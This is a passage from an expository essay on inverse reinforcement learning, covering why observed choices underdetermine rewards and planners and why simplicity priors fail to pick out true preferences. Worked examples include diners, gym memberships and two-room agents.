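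*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) similarly argues that the practical relevance of no-free-lunch theorems in machine learning depends on how well a learner's biases match the problems that arise. Later data can expose a poor match in prediction, but may never do so in value learning when rewards change over time.

### How many preferences explain any set of choices

Economists have studied a related count in which the planner is fixed and rational and only the preferences vary. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) consider someone who picks one item from every possible menu drawn from N items. They allow the person several preference orderings, and each choice must be the best on its menu according to at least one of them. They ask how many orderings are needed to explain all of the person's choices.

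A single preference ordering is often not enough to explain a person's choices. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken from a menu of chicken and steak, but picks steak when the menu also has frog's legs. No single ordering can explain both choices, because it would have to rank chicken above steak and steak above chicken. Two orderings are enough, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner may be inferring something about the kitchen from the presence of frog's legs.

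Kalai and colleagues show in their first proposition that N − 1 orderings are always enough to explain a person's choices among N items, however erratic those choices are. To prove this, they pick an item b that the person does not choose from the full menu. For every other item a, they create an ordering with a first and b second. If the person chooses some a other than b from a menu, the ordering with a first explains the choice. If the person chooses b, the menu is not the full one, so it lacks some item x. The ordering with x first and b second then makes b the best item available.

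Kalai and colleagues' second proposition is that the share of choice functions that need fewer than N − 1 orderings tends to zero as N grows. For 20 items, the bound in their proof puts this share below 0.2%. Explaining a typical choice function therefore takes nearly as many orderings as there are items, and they consider an explanation less meaningful the more orderings it needs.

The other two propositions show what goes wrong when an observer assumes the wrong planner. Suppose someone has a single ordering of N wines, by price, and always chooses the second-cheapest on the list. An observer who assumes that people always choose what they rank highest needs log₂ N orderings, rounded up, to explain these choices. With 16 wines that is four. To explain a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale, the same observer needs more than N − 6√N orderings and at most N −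 √N + 1, where N is now the number of candidates. With 10,000 candidates, that is between 9,401 and 9,901. In both cases one fixed rule looks to the observer like many changes of preference, as in the "reward only" explanations of the three-button machine.

The smallest number of orderings can also be hard to compute. In *The computational complexity of rationalizing boundedly rational choice behavior*, Demuynck (2011) proved that deciding whether K orderings suffice is NP-complete for any K of two or more. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

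### Narrow models and noisy choices

Models that allow fewer planners fit far fewer patterns of choice. *Bounded rationality is rare* (Giarlotta, Petralia and Watson, 2022) counts these patterns, called choice functions. With three items, there are 24 choice functions, and six of them (25%) can be explained by a single ordering of the items. With four items, there are 20,736, and only 0.12% can be explained this way. As the number of items grows, the share explained also tends to zero for each of 13 models of choice from the economic literature, though it falls less drastically at first. Most of these models allow for limits such as short attention or a bias toward the status quo.

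This is because a person who fits one of these models on a large set of items must also fit it on every smaller set. Thirty items can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the single-ordering model explains a quarter of the choice functions on each group. It therefore explains at most (1/4)¹⁰ of those on all thirty, or one in 1,048,576. Giarlotta and colleagues see this rarity as evidence that the models are testable, since a model that fits so few patterns could easily have failed. An unrestricted planner and reward can't fail this way because they can fit any pattern of choices.

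People also make mistakes, which increase the number of preference orderings needed to explain their choices. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, notes that someone with one ordering who occasionally slips may appear to have many. She penalises each ordering and each unexplained choice, and minimises the total penalty. She proves that, with enough data, this recovers the true number of orderings with high probability, provided that mistakes are rare and the orderings are few and lead to clearly different choices.

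Liang applied the method to milk purchases by 500 Danish households, which Crawford and Pendakur had explained with five preferences. The fifth preference accounted for only eight households, and Liang treated it as noise.

An observer who knows how many preferences a person has still does not know what they are. Liang proves that most sets of preference orderings imply the same choices as some other set, so the observer cannot tell the two sets apart even if the person never makes a mistake.

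## How much stays unknown when the planner is known

Many of the explanations counted above exist only because the observer does not know the planner. Cao and colleagues worked out what remains unknown when the observer knows exactly how the agent turns rewards into actions, but not the reward. They studied the *entropy-regularised agent*, which chooses better actions more often but not always. Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning assume this kind of agent. One number for each state remains undetermined if the reward is constant over time, and one for each state at each step if the reward may change at every step.

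### Softmax choice and the value function

A policy π now gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward f(s, a) can be any real number. The agent has a positive noise level λ and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the weight it gives to a reward one step later. It maximises its expected discounted reward plus a bonus at each step, equal to λ times the entropy of its choice. Entropy is higher when the agent spreads its probabilities more evenly, so the agent chooses almost at random when λ is large and nearly always chooses the best action when λ is near zero.

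The best policy for such an agent is a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

Here Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of the state s′ that follows. The *value function* V(s) is everything the agent can expect from state s onward, bonuses included, and it satisfies

V(s) = λ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/λ).

The denominator of the softmax is therefore exp(V(s)/λ). Taking logarithms gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and solving for the reward gives

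f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ E[V(s′)] + V(s).

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues' first theorem is that any function v of the state can take the place of V. To check this, we can choose any v and use it in the formula to define f. Then exp((f(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)])/λ) equals π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the equation for the value function gives back v(s), and the softmax gives back π. Because γ is below 1, no other function satisfies that equation, so v is the agent's value function under the reward f.

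### One free number for each state

With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one free value v(s) for each state.

In the single-state version of Armstrong's machine, the one free number only adds a constant to both rewards. An observer who knows the planner therefore learns which button the machine prefers and by how much. With more states, the free numbers can leave much about the rewards unknown.

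The following example is not in the paper but uses its formula. An agent lives in two rooms, A and B, and at each step either stays or moves to the other room. It chooses each action half the time in both rooms, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. Two of the rewards that fit are:

| Room and action | Reward if v is 0 in both rooms | Reward if v is 10 in A and 0 in B |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
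| A, move | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| B, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| B, move | −0.69 | −9.69 |

Under the first reward, all actions are equally good for the agent. Under the second, it gains a lot by leaving A and loses about as much by going back. Being in A is worth 10 because the agent can collect the reward for leaving, which exactly offsets the loss from going back.

In these rooms, it doesn't matter which of the two is right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that all the rewards that fit a softmax agent rank its possible policies in the same order, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. This is because the free terms cancel along any path. Each step adds v(s) and subtracts γ v(s′), and the next step adds the subtracted amount back, so only v of the starting state remains. Researchers call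 this kind of change to a reward *potential shaping*.

But suppose a builder alters the door so that moving out of A leads straight back into A. Both actions in A now lead to the same place. The indifferent agent still chooses at random, but for the other agent the actions differ by 9 in reward, so it uses the door about 8,100 times for each time it stays. Skalse and Abate prove in general that a reward inferred in one environment may have the wrong best policies in another, however similar the two environments are.

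Their analysis also covers rewards that depend on the state that follows an action. Moving reward from one possible next state to another then doesn't affect the policy, provided the action's average reward stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that this redistribution and potential shaping are the only sources of ambiguity in the reward for a closely related softmax agent.

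### Rewards that change at every step

If the reward may change over T steps, the value function also depends on the date, and the same rearrangement gives

f(t, s, a) = λ log π_t(a|s) − γ E[v(t + 1, s′)] + v(t, s).

The values v(t, s) are free at every step from 1 to T, which gives nT free numbers. Only v(T + 1, s) is fixed, because it is the terminal reward, which the agent gets for ending in state s.

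With 5 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, the reward history has 5 × 3 × 20 = 300 unknown numbers. The policy history gives 5 × 2 × 20 = 200 constraints, which leaves 100 numbers free. Each additional step observed adds 15 unknowns and 10 constraints, so the gap grows by 5.

This agent foresees changes in its reward, but the count of free numbers is the same for an agent that does not. Such an agent plans at each step as though its current reward will last forever, so the observer faces a separate static problem at each step, and each problem leaves n numbers free.

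Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same freedom remains with infinitely many states and actions. They also allow for states the agent never reaches, where its behaviour puts no limit on the reward.

In the two-room example, a large change in reward can leave the agent's policy unchanged. If we take the indifferent agent and set v to 10 in room A at step 10 only, the formula raises both rewards in A at step 10 by 10, and lowers the reward at step 9 by 9 for any action that leads to A. At step 9, the loss of 9 cancels the discounted value of the later gain, 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent still chooses at random. Its policy is the same at every step, although its reward function changes at steps 9, 10 and 11.

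The free values also leave room for a reward that merely copies the behaviour. If the terminal reward is zero, the observer can set v to zero everywhere, and the formula becomes

f(t, s, a) = λ log π_t(a|s).

The reward for an action is now λ times the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. With λ = 1, an action taken 90% of the time gets −0.11 and one taken 10% of the time gets −2.30. This is a softened form of the policy-copying reward, and it fits every policy history in which each action has nonzero probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that fitting a reward of this form is equivalent to plain imitation, or choosing the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable.

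Setting v to zero means assuming that the agent has nothing to look forward to, or that all its futures are equally good. Cao and colleagues observe that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume something like this, since they treat the agent as if it cared only about the present. Other algorithms use a different rule to pick one reward from the set. For example, Shehab and colleagues choose the history with the fewest changes, and *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares. But the behaviour fits the other rewards in the set just as well.

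### What an observer gains by assuming a constant reward

An observer who knows that the reward is constant can do much better. The agent's policy still changes because less and less time remains, and these changes give the observer information about the reward.

In the two-room example with a terminal reward of zero, only the immediate reward matters at the last step. If the agent chooses at random then, staying and moving must have the same reward within each room. One step earlier, the agent also considers which room it will be in at the end. If it still chooses at random, the two rooms must be equally good, so two steps are enough to show that this agent is indifferent to everything.

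Cao and colleagues prove a general version, which extends a result by Kim and colleagues for deterministic environments. The observer can recover the reward up to an added constant if they know the terminal reward and the agent's policy at every step, and if the environment meets two conditions. First, there must be a single moment, just before the end, at which the agent could be in any of the states. Second, for n states, different sequences of actions must give n ways of dividing the agent's time among the states, none of which is a weighted combination of the others. If only the first condition holds, other rewards still fit.

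The conditions exclude some simple environments. Suppose the agent must switch between two rooms at every step. The observer could add any amount c to all the rewards in one room and subtract c/γ from all those in the other without changing the agent's behavior, because the agent alternates between the rooms whatever it does. Letting the agent stay where it starts is enough to break this alternation. If the environment is deterministic and the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d moves, then d + 1 steps are enough.

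The assumption of a constant reward is also testable. In the example with 5 states, 3 actions and 20 steps, a constant reward has only 15 unknown numbers but must satisfy 200 constraints. Most policy histories therefore fit no constant reward, and an observer who sees one of these and is sure of the planner can conclude that the reward changed. But no policy history can show that the reward stayed the same, because even when a constant reward fits perfectly, the formula gives changing reward histories that fit equally well, with 100 numbers free to vary.

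### Two environments

The altered door suggests another way to recover a constant reward. Before the alteration, an agent that chooses at random in A may be indifferent, or it may like leaving A and dislike coming back. Afterward, both actions in A lead to A, so the agent's choices depend only on the difference in immediate reward. If it now uses the door 8,100 times for each time it stays, using the door gives 9 more reward than staying. Because the reward is constant, the same difference held before the alteration, so the value of A must have exceeded that of B by 10. This determines the whole reward except for a constant.

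Cao and colleagues prove that this works whenever two environments are different enough. They are different enough if potential shaping can explain a gap between two candidate rewards in both environments at once only when the shaping function is constant in at least one of them. Changing the discount factor often has the same effect as changing the environment, because it alters the weight of the future relative to the present.

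They tested this with a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. The observer knew the transition probabilities and the agent's exact policy, so there was no sampling error. Given only the policy for a discount factor of 0.95, their algorithm found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but differed from the true reward. They then added the policy of an agent with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.25. From six random starting points, the algorithm consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller than with one policy.

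In practice, the environments also have to differ substantially. If they are nearly alike, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the inferred reward. Since an observer can't easily change how patient a person is, using two discount factors will usually mean observing two people and assuming they want the same things.

The method fails if the reward may have changed between the environments. In the earlier example, the agent chose at random before the builder came and then used the door 8,100 times for each time it stayed. The observer inferred that it had always liked leaving A, but it may instead have been indifferent before and come to like the door afterward. Each environment then has its own reward, and the policies in one don't constrain the free numbers in the other. With 5 states and 3 actions, a constant reward has 15 unknowns, and the two environments give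 20 constraints. Two separate rewards have 30 unknowns, so 10 numbers stay free, as they would if the observer had studied two unrelated agents.

This is a problem for anyone studying preference change, because the events people think cause it, such as a new job or a move abroad, usually change the environment too.

### Stronger preference or less noise?

So far the observer has known λ, and λ has stayed the same. Suppose now that the noise level may vary, with the value λ_t at step t. In a setting with one state and two actions, A and B, the softmax reduces to

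log(π_t(A)/π_t(B)) = (f(t, A) − f(t, B))/λ_t.

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. If the agent goes from choosing A 73% of the time to 88%, the log-odds double from about 1 to about 2. The agent may now prefer A twice as strongly with the same noise, or its preference may be unchanged with half the noise. It may even prefer A half as strongly as before with a quarter of the noise, and so choose A more reliably. The observer learns only the ratio of preference strength to noise.

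*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in competitive games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves like an erratic player with a lot at stake. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) concludes that any claim about the right noise level is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

If neither the reward nor the noise level changes, not knowing the noise level hardly matters. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong guess only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive number, which doesn't change the ranking of policies. When the noise varies and the observer assumes that it doesn't, the multiplier differs from step to step, and the inferred reward history contains changes that never happened. If the observer instead treats the noise parameter λ_t as unknown at every step, the 20-step example gains 20 unknowns, so 120 numbers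 stay free instead of 100.

One remedy is to fix the scale by definition. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models a reward as a weighted sum of several features and requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so that choices can determine the weights and the noise separately. This convention is sensible for comparing what matters to a person at one time, but over time it treats any change in the overall scale of the reward as a change in the noise. If someone comes to care twice as much about every feature, the weights stay the same and the estimated noise halves.

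Relative preferences are easier to recover, at least with a single state. Suppose a café customer chooses coffee 67% of the time, tea 24% and water 9%, so the log-odds of coffee over tea and of tea over water are both about 1. If her noise halves, both log-odds double and she chooses water 1.6% of the time. If only her preference for coffee over tea doubles, she chooses water 4.2% of the time. A change in noise common to all three drinks couldn't produce the second result, because it would leave the ratio between the two log-odds unchanged.

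The observer can also tell which option the agent prefers, but only because λ_t is positive. An agent that chooses A more than half the time must then get more reward from A. If λ_t could be negative, reversing the signs of both the reward and λ_t would leave every probability the same, as with the pair (−p, −R) in the original theorem. Requiring λ_t to be positive is a normative assumption that rules out this reversal at every step.

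That assumption is mild, but it works only if nothing except reward and noise affects the choice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives each comparison between two options its own non-negative attention multiplier, which plays the role of 1/λ_t. With only this multiplier, any reward fits if it ranks each pair the way the person usually chooses, with ties only where the choices are even. If the model also includes defaults, which are leanings towards an option regardless of its reward, then any reward fits. For example, log-odds of 1 in favour of A may come from a default of 3 towards A and a preference of 2 for B. Similarly, a person who keeps buying the same newspaper may like it, or may prefer another and buy this one from habit.

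### Errors about how the agent discounts

An error in the discount factor can distort the inferred reward more than an error in the noise level. Skalse and Abate prove that in any environment where actions affect what happens next, an error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward not even roughly correct. They prove the same for errors in the transition probabilities.

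This can happen in the two-room example. If v is 1,000 in A and 0 in B, with no constant, the agent gets 100 for staying in A, 1,000 for leaving it, 0 for staying in B and −900 for going back to A. With a discount factor of 0.9, these amounts cancel exactly, so the agent chooses at random. With 0.89, the best plan is to leave A and stay in B. With 0.91, it is to go to A and stay there. An observer who sees random choices and wrongly assumes 0.89 will conclude that the agent is indifferent at 0.89, although its true reward favours B at that discount factor.

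The theorems concern the worst case, and few people are likely to have large rewards that cancel so neatly. But the theorems do show that being nearly right about the planner does not guarantee being nearly right about the reward.

People may not have a discount factor at all. A discount factor reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion with each further step of delay, which is called exponential discounting. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. A reward t steps away then has a weight such as 1/(1 + t), which falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0.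 At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, better than going home. Once the person has paid, exercising and then enjoying the benefits is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, worse than going home.

People with the same unchanging reward function can act in three different ways, depending on how they deal with this reversal. A *resolute* planner sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* planner doesn't foresee the change of mind, so buys the membership but then goes home. A *sophisticated* planner foresees it and goes home without paying.

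Suppose an observer sees the naïve planner pay and go home, and wrongly assumes exponential discounting without noise. If the reward is constant and going home is worth 0, the observer must infer that buying a membership is worth at least 0, since the person could have gone home at once. Its true value is −1. An observer who allows the reward to change can more naturally explain the behavior by supposing that the person wanted to exercise when they paid and then stopped wanting to. This explanation is also wrong, though people also explain unused gym memberships this way.

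Correcting the error about discounting doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate prove that when an observer knows the discount function and knows that the agent is a noisy version of the naïve or the sophisticated planner, one number for each state remains undetermined, as with exponential discounting, though the harm this can do is different. A helper might want to use exponential discounting to plan on the person's behalf, because it is the only kind that never leads to reversals like the one at the gym. But for any true reward, there is another that produces exactly the same behaviour and has different best policies under exponential discounting, unless the two ways of discounting give the same weight to a delay of one step. This holds in every environment that always comes to an end and in which actions have some effect on where the agent goes. The helper may therefore know exactly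 how the person plans and still not be able to tell whether they would be better off joining the gym.

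## Why short descriptions do not exclude degenerate explanations

An observer who doesn't know the planner must choose among explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't exclude the degenerate ones, even though an agent that wants one thing and pursues it seems simpler than one whose wants and planning both reverse every week. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this for decompositions of a single policy. Their argument extends to policy histories, where simplicity also fails to settle whether the reward or the planner changed.

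### Simplicity in bits

The *description length* of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it:

K(x) = min { |q| : U(q) = x }.

Here q is a program, |q| is its length, and U is the interpreter of the programming language. A record of a thousand salads has a short program, because a loop can print "salad" a thousand times, though the program must still contain the number 1,000. A record of a thousand coin flips usually has no program much shorter than the record, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. A count in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) implies that fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits.

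A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as every program marks its own end. As with compatible pairs, observation doesn't change the odds between programs that output exactly the observed data. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the formula for these odds. If one of these programs is 5 bits longer than another, it is therefore 32 times less likely both before and after the observation.

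Description length depends on the programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another if it first reads an interpreter, so for any object, the lengths in two languages never differ by more than the length of an interpreter. But that interpreter may be long. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) collect some estimates in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* Andrei Kolmogorov, who published the definition in 1965, expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Leonid Levin, who proposed a specific language, thought that one version of it might reduce the difference to several tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues recall that a Pascal interpreter for an early home computer took several kilobytes, which suggests 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

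No program can compute description length for every object, so nobody can apply this prior exactly. But the 2018 argument works by proving that two description lengths are close, which is possible without knowing either of them.

### Near-ties for a single policy

The argument, which is Proposition 7 in the paper, has two steps. Start with any planner and reward (p, R) compatible with the policy π, and take the shortest program that outputs the pair. Add an instruction to apply p to R, and the program outputs π instead. If the instruction takes a bits, then

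K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

So no compatible pair, including the true one, can be more than a bits shorter than the policy.

Now take the shortest program for π and wrap it in a few more lines. "Return π whatever the reward" gives the indifferent planner, which goes with a reward of zero. "Return 1 if π takes this action, otherwise 0" gives the policy-copying reward, which goes with the greedy planner, a short loop that looks for the highest reward. The version with both signs reversed needs two minus signs as well. If the wrapping never takes more than b bits, then

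K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(p, R) + a + b.

Neither step depends on how complicated the agent is. Even if a human policy took a billion bits to describe, the degenerate pairs would still be within a + b bits of the shortest compatible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if conversions of this kind never add more than c bits, and reasonable if c seems intuitively small. They admit that some languages are unreasonable. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs the true pair and every other pair requires an extremely long program. The true pair would then be the simplest, but only because the designer already knew which one it was.

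The proposition shows only that the degenerate pairs are nearly as short as any other compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that they are shorter than the true pair, but their critics dispute this, and the proposition does not settle it. Pairs that are close in length can also differ greatly in probability. If a + b is 50 bits, a simplicity prior could still favour the true pair by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Levin similarly observed that when description length appears in an exponent, as it does here, a constant of more than a few tens of bits is too large to be of practical use.

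### Near-ties for a whole history

The two steps also work for a policy history H = (π₁, …, π_T), although this extension is not in the paper. An account of the history gives a planner and a reward for every step. Adding a short loop that applies each planner to its reward turns a program that outputs such an account into one that outputs H. The shortest program for any compatible account therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for H.

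Conversely, a short loop can turn the shortest program for H into either of two very different explanations. In the first, the planner is always greedy and the reward at each step is the policy-copying reward for that step's policy, so the agent always chose what it wanted most, which at every moment was exactly what it did. In the second, the reward is always R and the planner at each step is the indifferent planner for that step's policy, so the agent's way of choosing changed while its wants stayed the same. The second explanation needs an extra K(R) bits to describe the reward, which is very few if R is zero everywhere, or 1 for every burger and 0 for everything else.

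The same few lines of code can loop over every policy in the list whether it has ten entries or ten million, so the added length doesn't grow with T. If a true explanation exists, it can be shorter than these two by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the observation lasts.

In prediction, more data would eventually cancel an advantage that came from the choice of language. If one theory predicts a person's lunch correctly every day and another gives even odds between two meals, the second loses one bit to the first each day. After 50 days, that would cancel even a 50-bit advantage. But compatible accounts all predict the same lunches, so more data never reduces the advantage one has over another.

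Following a simple law does not show that a change of taste is real. Suppose a coffee drinker takes one gram less sugar every month for five years. At 4 bits a month, recording each amount separately would take 240 bits, whereas a formula might take 20. The formula gives a short account in which she wants one gram less each month. But it also shortens the record of what she did, and both degenerate accounts are built from the shortest program for that record. The same 20-bit formula can describe a planner that drifts a little further each month from an unchanging preference for sweet coffee. Any law that compresses the behaviour saves the degenerate accounts just as many bits, apart from the fixed number of bits needed for the loop.

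### Reversing the signs on chosen dates

Proposition 8 in the paper is about the reversed pair (−p, −R), which differs from (p, R) by two minus signs and so has almost the same description length. Over time there are many more reversals. For each step, choose a sign s_t that is either +1 or −1. Then

(s_t p_t)(s_t R_t) = p_t(s_t s_t R_t) = p_t(R_t) = π_t,

because each sign cancels itself. If both the planner and the reward may change, the signs can be chosen separately at every step, which gives 2^T patterns. For T = 100 that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

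A simplicity prior makes most of these patterns very unlikely, because a typical one takes about 100 bits to describe. Patterns that rarely switch sign have much shorter descriptions. With 100 steps, two patterns never switch and 198 switch exactly once, since there are 99 places for the switch and two starting signs. Specifying one of these 200 patterns takes 7.6 bits. Another 9,702 patterns switch twice and take about 13 bits each. Regular patterns, such as a reversal every Sunday, also have short descriptions, even if they switch often.

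Suppose a pianist has practised daily for forty years because she loves music. Her practice would look the same under an explanation with one switch, in which she came to hate music at the age of thirty and, on the same day, began to choose whatever she hated most. A preference for simplicity penalises this explanation because it has to include the date of the switch, but the penalty would grow by only a few bits over the rest of her life, as there would be more dates to choose from.

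### Sixty days of salad and forty of burgers

A person eats salad for 60 days and then burgers for 40. Let a meal she wants have a reward of 1 and the other meal a reward of −1. The greedy planner picks the meal she wants, and the anti-greedy or "perverse" planner picks the other one. Four accounts fit with no more than one change in each of her wants and her planning, on the day her meals change:

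| Account | What she wants, days 1–60 | What she wants, days 61–100 | Planner, days 1–60 | Planner, days 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste changes | salad | burgers | greedy | greedy |
| Her planner turns perverse | salad | salad | greedy | perverse |
| Her planner recovers | burgers | burgers | perverse | greedy |
| She is perverse throughout | burgers | salad | perverse | perverse |

Every account has to include the date of the change, because each one is enough to work out what she ate and when. There are 99 possible dates, so specifying one takes log₂ 99, or about 6.6, bits. Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015) explain in *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times* that using log₂ N bits for a whole number between 1 and N amounts to treating all N values as equally likely. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) describes a similar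 penalty for each change in a series of measurements. Choosing the shortest description therefore favours a record with one change over a record with ten, but it doesn't settle what changed, because the four accounts are equally long apart from a few minus signs.

These explanations are also sign reversals of one another. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward from day 61 onward changes the explanation from a change of taste to a planner that becomes perverse. Reversing them through day 60 gives the planner that recovers, and reversing them on all 100 days gives the person who is perverse throughout. These reversals add especially little to the length of the description because they reuse a date that the account already contains.

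The other 196 patterns with one switch require a second date, which adds 6.6 bits and makes each of them about 99 times less likely than any of the four. Together, though, they still have about half as much weight as the four combined. A simplicity prior can therefore make each complicated explanation unlikely and still leave a good chance that one of them is true.

Li and colleagues, who were looking for sudden shifts in temperature records, wanted to use fewer bits for some dates than for others. Weather stations often keep logs of when someone moved the station or replaced a gauge. A shift is more plausible on a logged date than on any other, so it should take fewer bits to describe. An observer may have similar information about a diner. Suppose she moved in with a burger enthusiast on day 60, and the observer thinks that if her taste changed at all, there is a 50% chance that it changed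 then. The date of a taste change now takes one bit to describe. If a change of planner is still equally likely on any date, a change of taste is the better explanation by about 50 to 1. If she had hit her head on day 60 instead, the observer might give the shorter code to a change of planner on that date. Such information helps only because the observer already has a view about which events change tastes and which change planning.

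### Five extra bits

An observer may also assign different description lengths to different kinds of change. If a change of taste takes 5 more bits to describe than a change of planner, the two accounts in which only her planner changes are 32 times as likely as the two in which only her taste changes. The observer could have calculated this ratio before her first meal, because it is the same for any record with one switch, whenever the switch occurs. With three switches, it is 32³, or 32,768, times as likely that her planner changed every time as that her taste did. If a change of planner takes the extra 5 bits instead, all these odds are reversed.

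Many economists hold tastes fixed and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices, incomes or information. This convention works like a very large penalty on changes in taste. It is often useful, and it discourages lazy explanations in which people do something new simply because they now like it. But economists who follow it can't cite their results as evidence that tastes are stable.

The next table gives the probability of each account under several sets of charges, assuming that one of the four is true.

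| Account | No extra charge | 5 bits for a change of taste | 5 bits for a change of planner | 5 bits for a change of taste, 10 for any perverse planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her taste changes | 25% | 1.5% | 48.5% | 94.0% |
| Her planner turns perverse | 25% | 48.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Her planner recovers | 25% | 48.5% | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| She is perverse throughout | 25% | 1.5% | 48.5% | 0.1% |

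An observer who penalizes only changes of taste becomes 97% sure that her planner changed, but still can't tell whether to cook her salad or burgers. On day 100 she wants salad if her planner turned perverse and burgers if it recovered, and the two are equally likely. The last column adds a penalty of 10 bits for any spell of perverse planning, which makes a change of taste by far the best explanation. Most people would have chosen that explanation at the start, but they would have relied on much the same assumption, that people seldom choose what they want least, and that assumption doesn't come from her meals.

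The division of her behaviour into wants and planning is nonidentified, like the quantities Poirier studied. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) says that many analysts overlook this problem and report interval estimates for such quantities anyway. Odds of 32 to 1 would look like a finding to anyone who didn't know that they came from the 5 bits the analyst chose.

*Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) points out that data may still bear indirectly on such a quantity if the quantity is tied to something the data do reveal. Suppose the observer believes that a person is either someone whose taste has a 1% chance of changing each day or someone whose planner has a 20% chance, and considers both equally likely. A single switch in 100 daily meals then favours a change of taste by nearly 60 million to 1, because the second kind of person would be expected to switch about 20 times.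 But if the observer swaps the two rates, the same meals favour a change of planner by the same odds, and no record of meals can show which kind of change is the rare one.

The choice of programming language can have the same effect as an explicit penalty. If a language can change a planner with a short command but needs a longer routine to change a reward, its users will favour planner drift without deciding to. According to sources cited by Bauwens and colleagues, reasonable languages can be expected to differ by tens, hundreds or thousands of bits, so a difference of 5 bits is tiny. An observer who appeals to simplicity "in general" therefore still has to choose a language.

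### Counting running time

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run, but a person has to decide what to have for lunch before lunch is over. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggested requiring a planner that is quick to compute, expecting this to exclude a fully rational planner with every human bias rewritten as a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann examine priors of this kind in an appendix. They use two measures, in which l is the length of a program and t is the number of operations needed to get the policy from the planner and the reward:

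Kt = l(planner) + l(reward) + log t

KT = l(planner) + l(reward) + t.

Both Kt and KT seem to penalize the policy-copying reward, because the greedy planner computes the reward of every available action, and each computation runs the whole policy. With 1,000 actions, the planner runs the policy 1,000 times instead of once. This adds only about 10 bits under Kt, which counts the logarithm of the running time, but it could make the pair's complexity prohibitively high under KT.

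In Proposition 10, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs are still not excluded. The indifferent planner does not use the reward, so it takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The greedy planner can be sped up by letting it read the program that computes the reward. If that program has the form "run this policy and return 1 if the action matches", the planner runs the policy once and takes the resulting action. Otherwise it searches through the actions as usual. It always picks the same action as the ordinary greedy planner, so it is still greedy.

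The paper doesn't cover histories, but the result carries over to them if the date is part of the state, because the whole history is then a single policy. However, if the planner rechecked the form of the reward every day, and each check took 20 operations, the checks would add 20T to KT, and the degenerate account's disadvantage would grow with the record. Checking only once, at the start, avoids this. Under Kt, the daily checks would add at most a constant number of bits, because they would multiply the running time by at most a constant.

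Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that similar tricks would defeat many other measures of simplicity, but they don't prove it. Rohin Shah, who introduced the repost of Armstrong's article, noted that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every form of regularisation (the penalties that machine-learning researchers use to keep models simple). He still took the proof as a sign that regularisation would not be enough.

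### Dividing complexity between planner and reward

All the degenerate pairs have nearly all of their complexity in either the planner or the reward, so limiting the complexity of only one does not exclude them all. A limit on the reward still permits a reward of zero, and a limit on the planner still permits the greedy planner. Over time, a limit on changes in the reward permits a constant reward with a drifting planner, and a limit on changes in the planner permits a reward that changes to match the behaviour.

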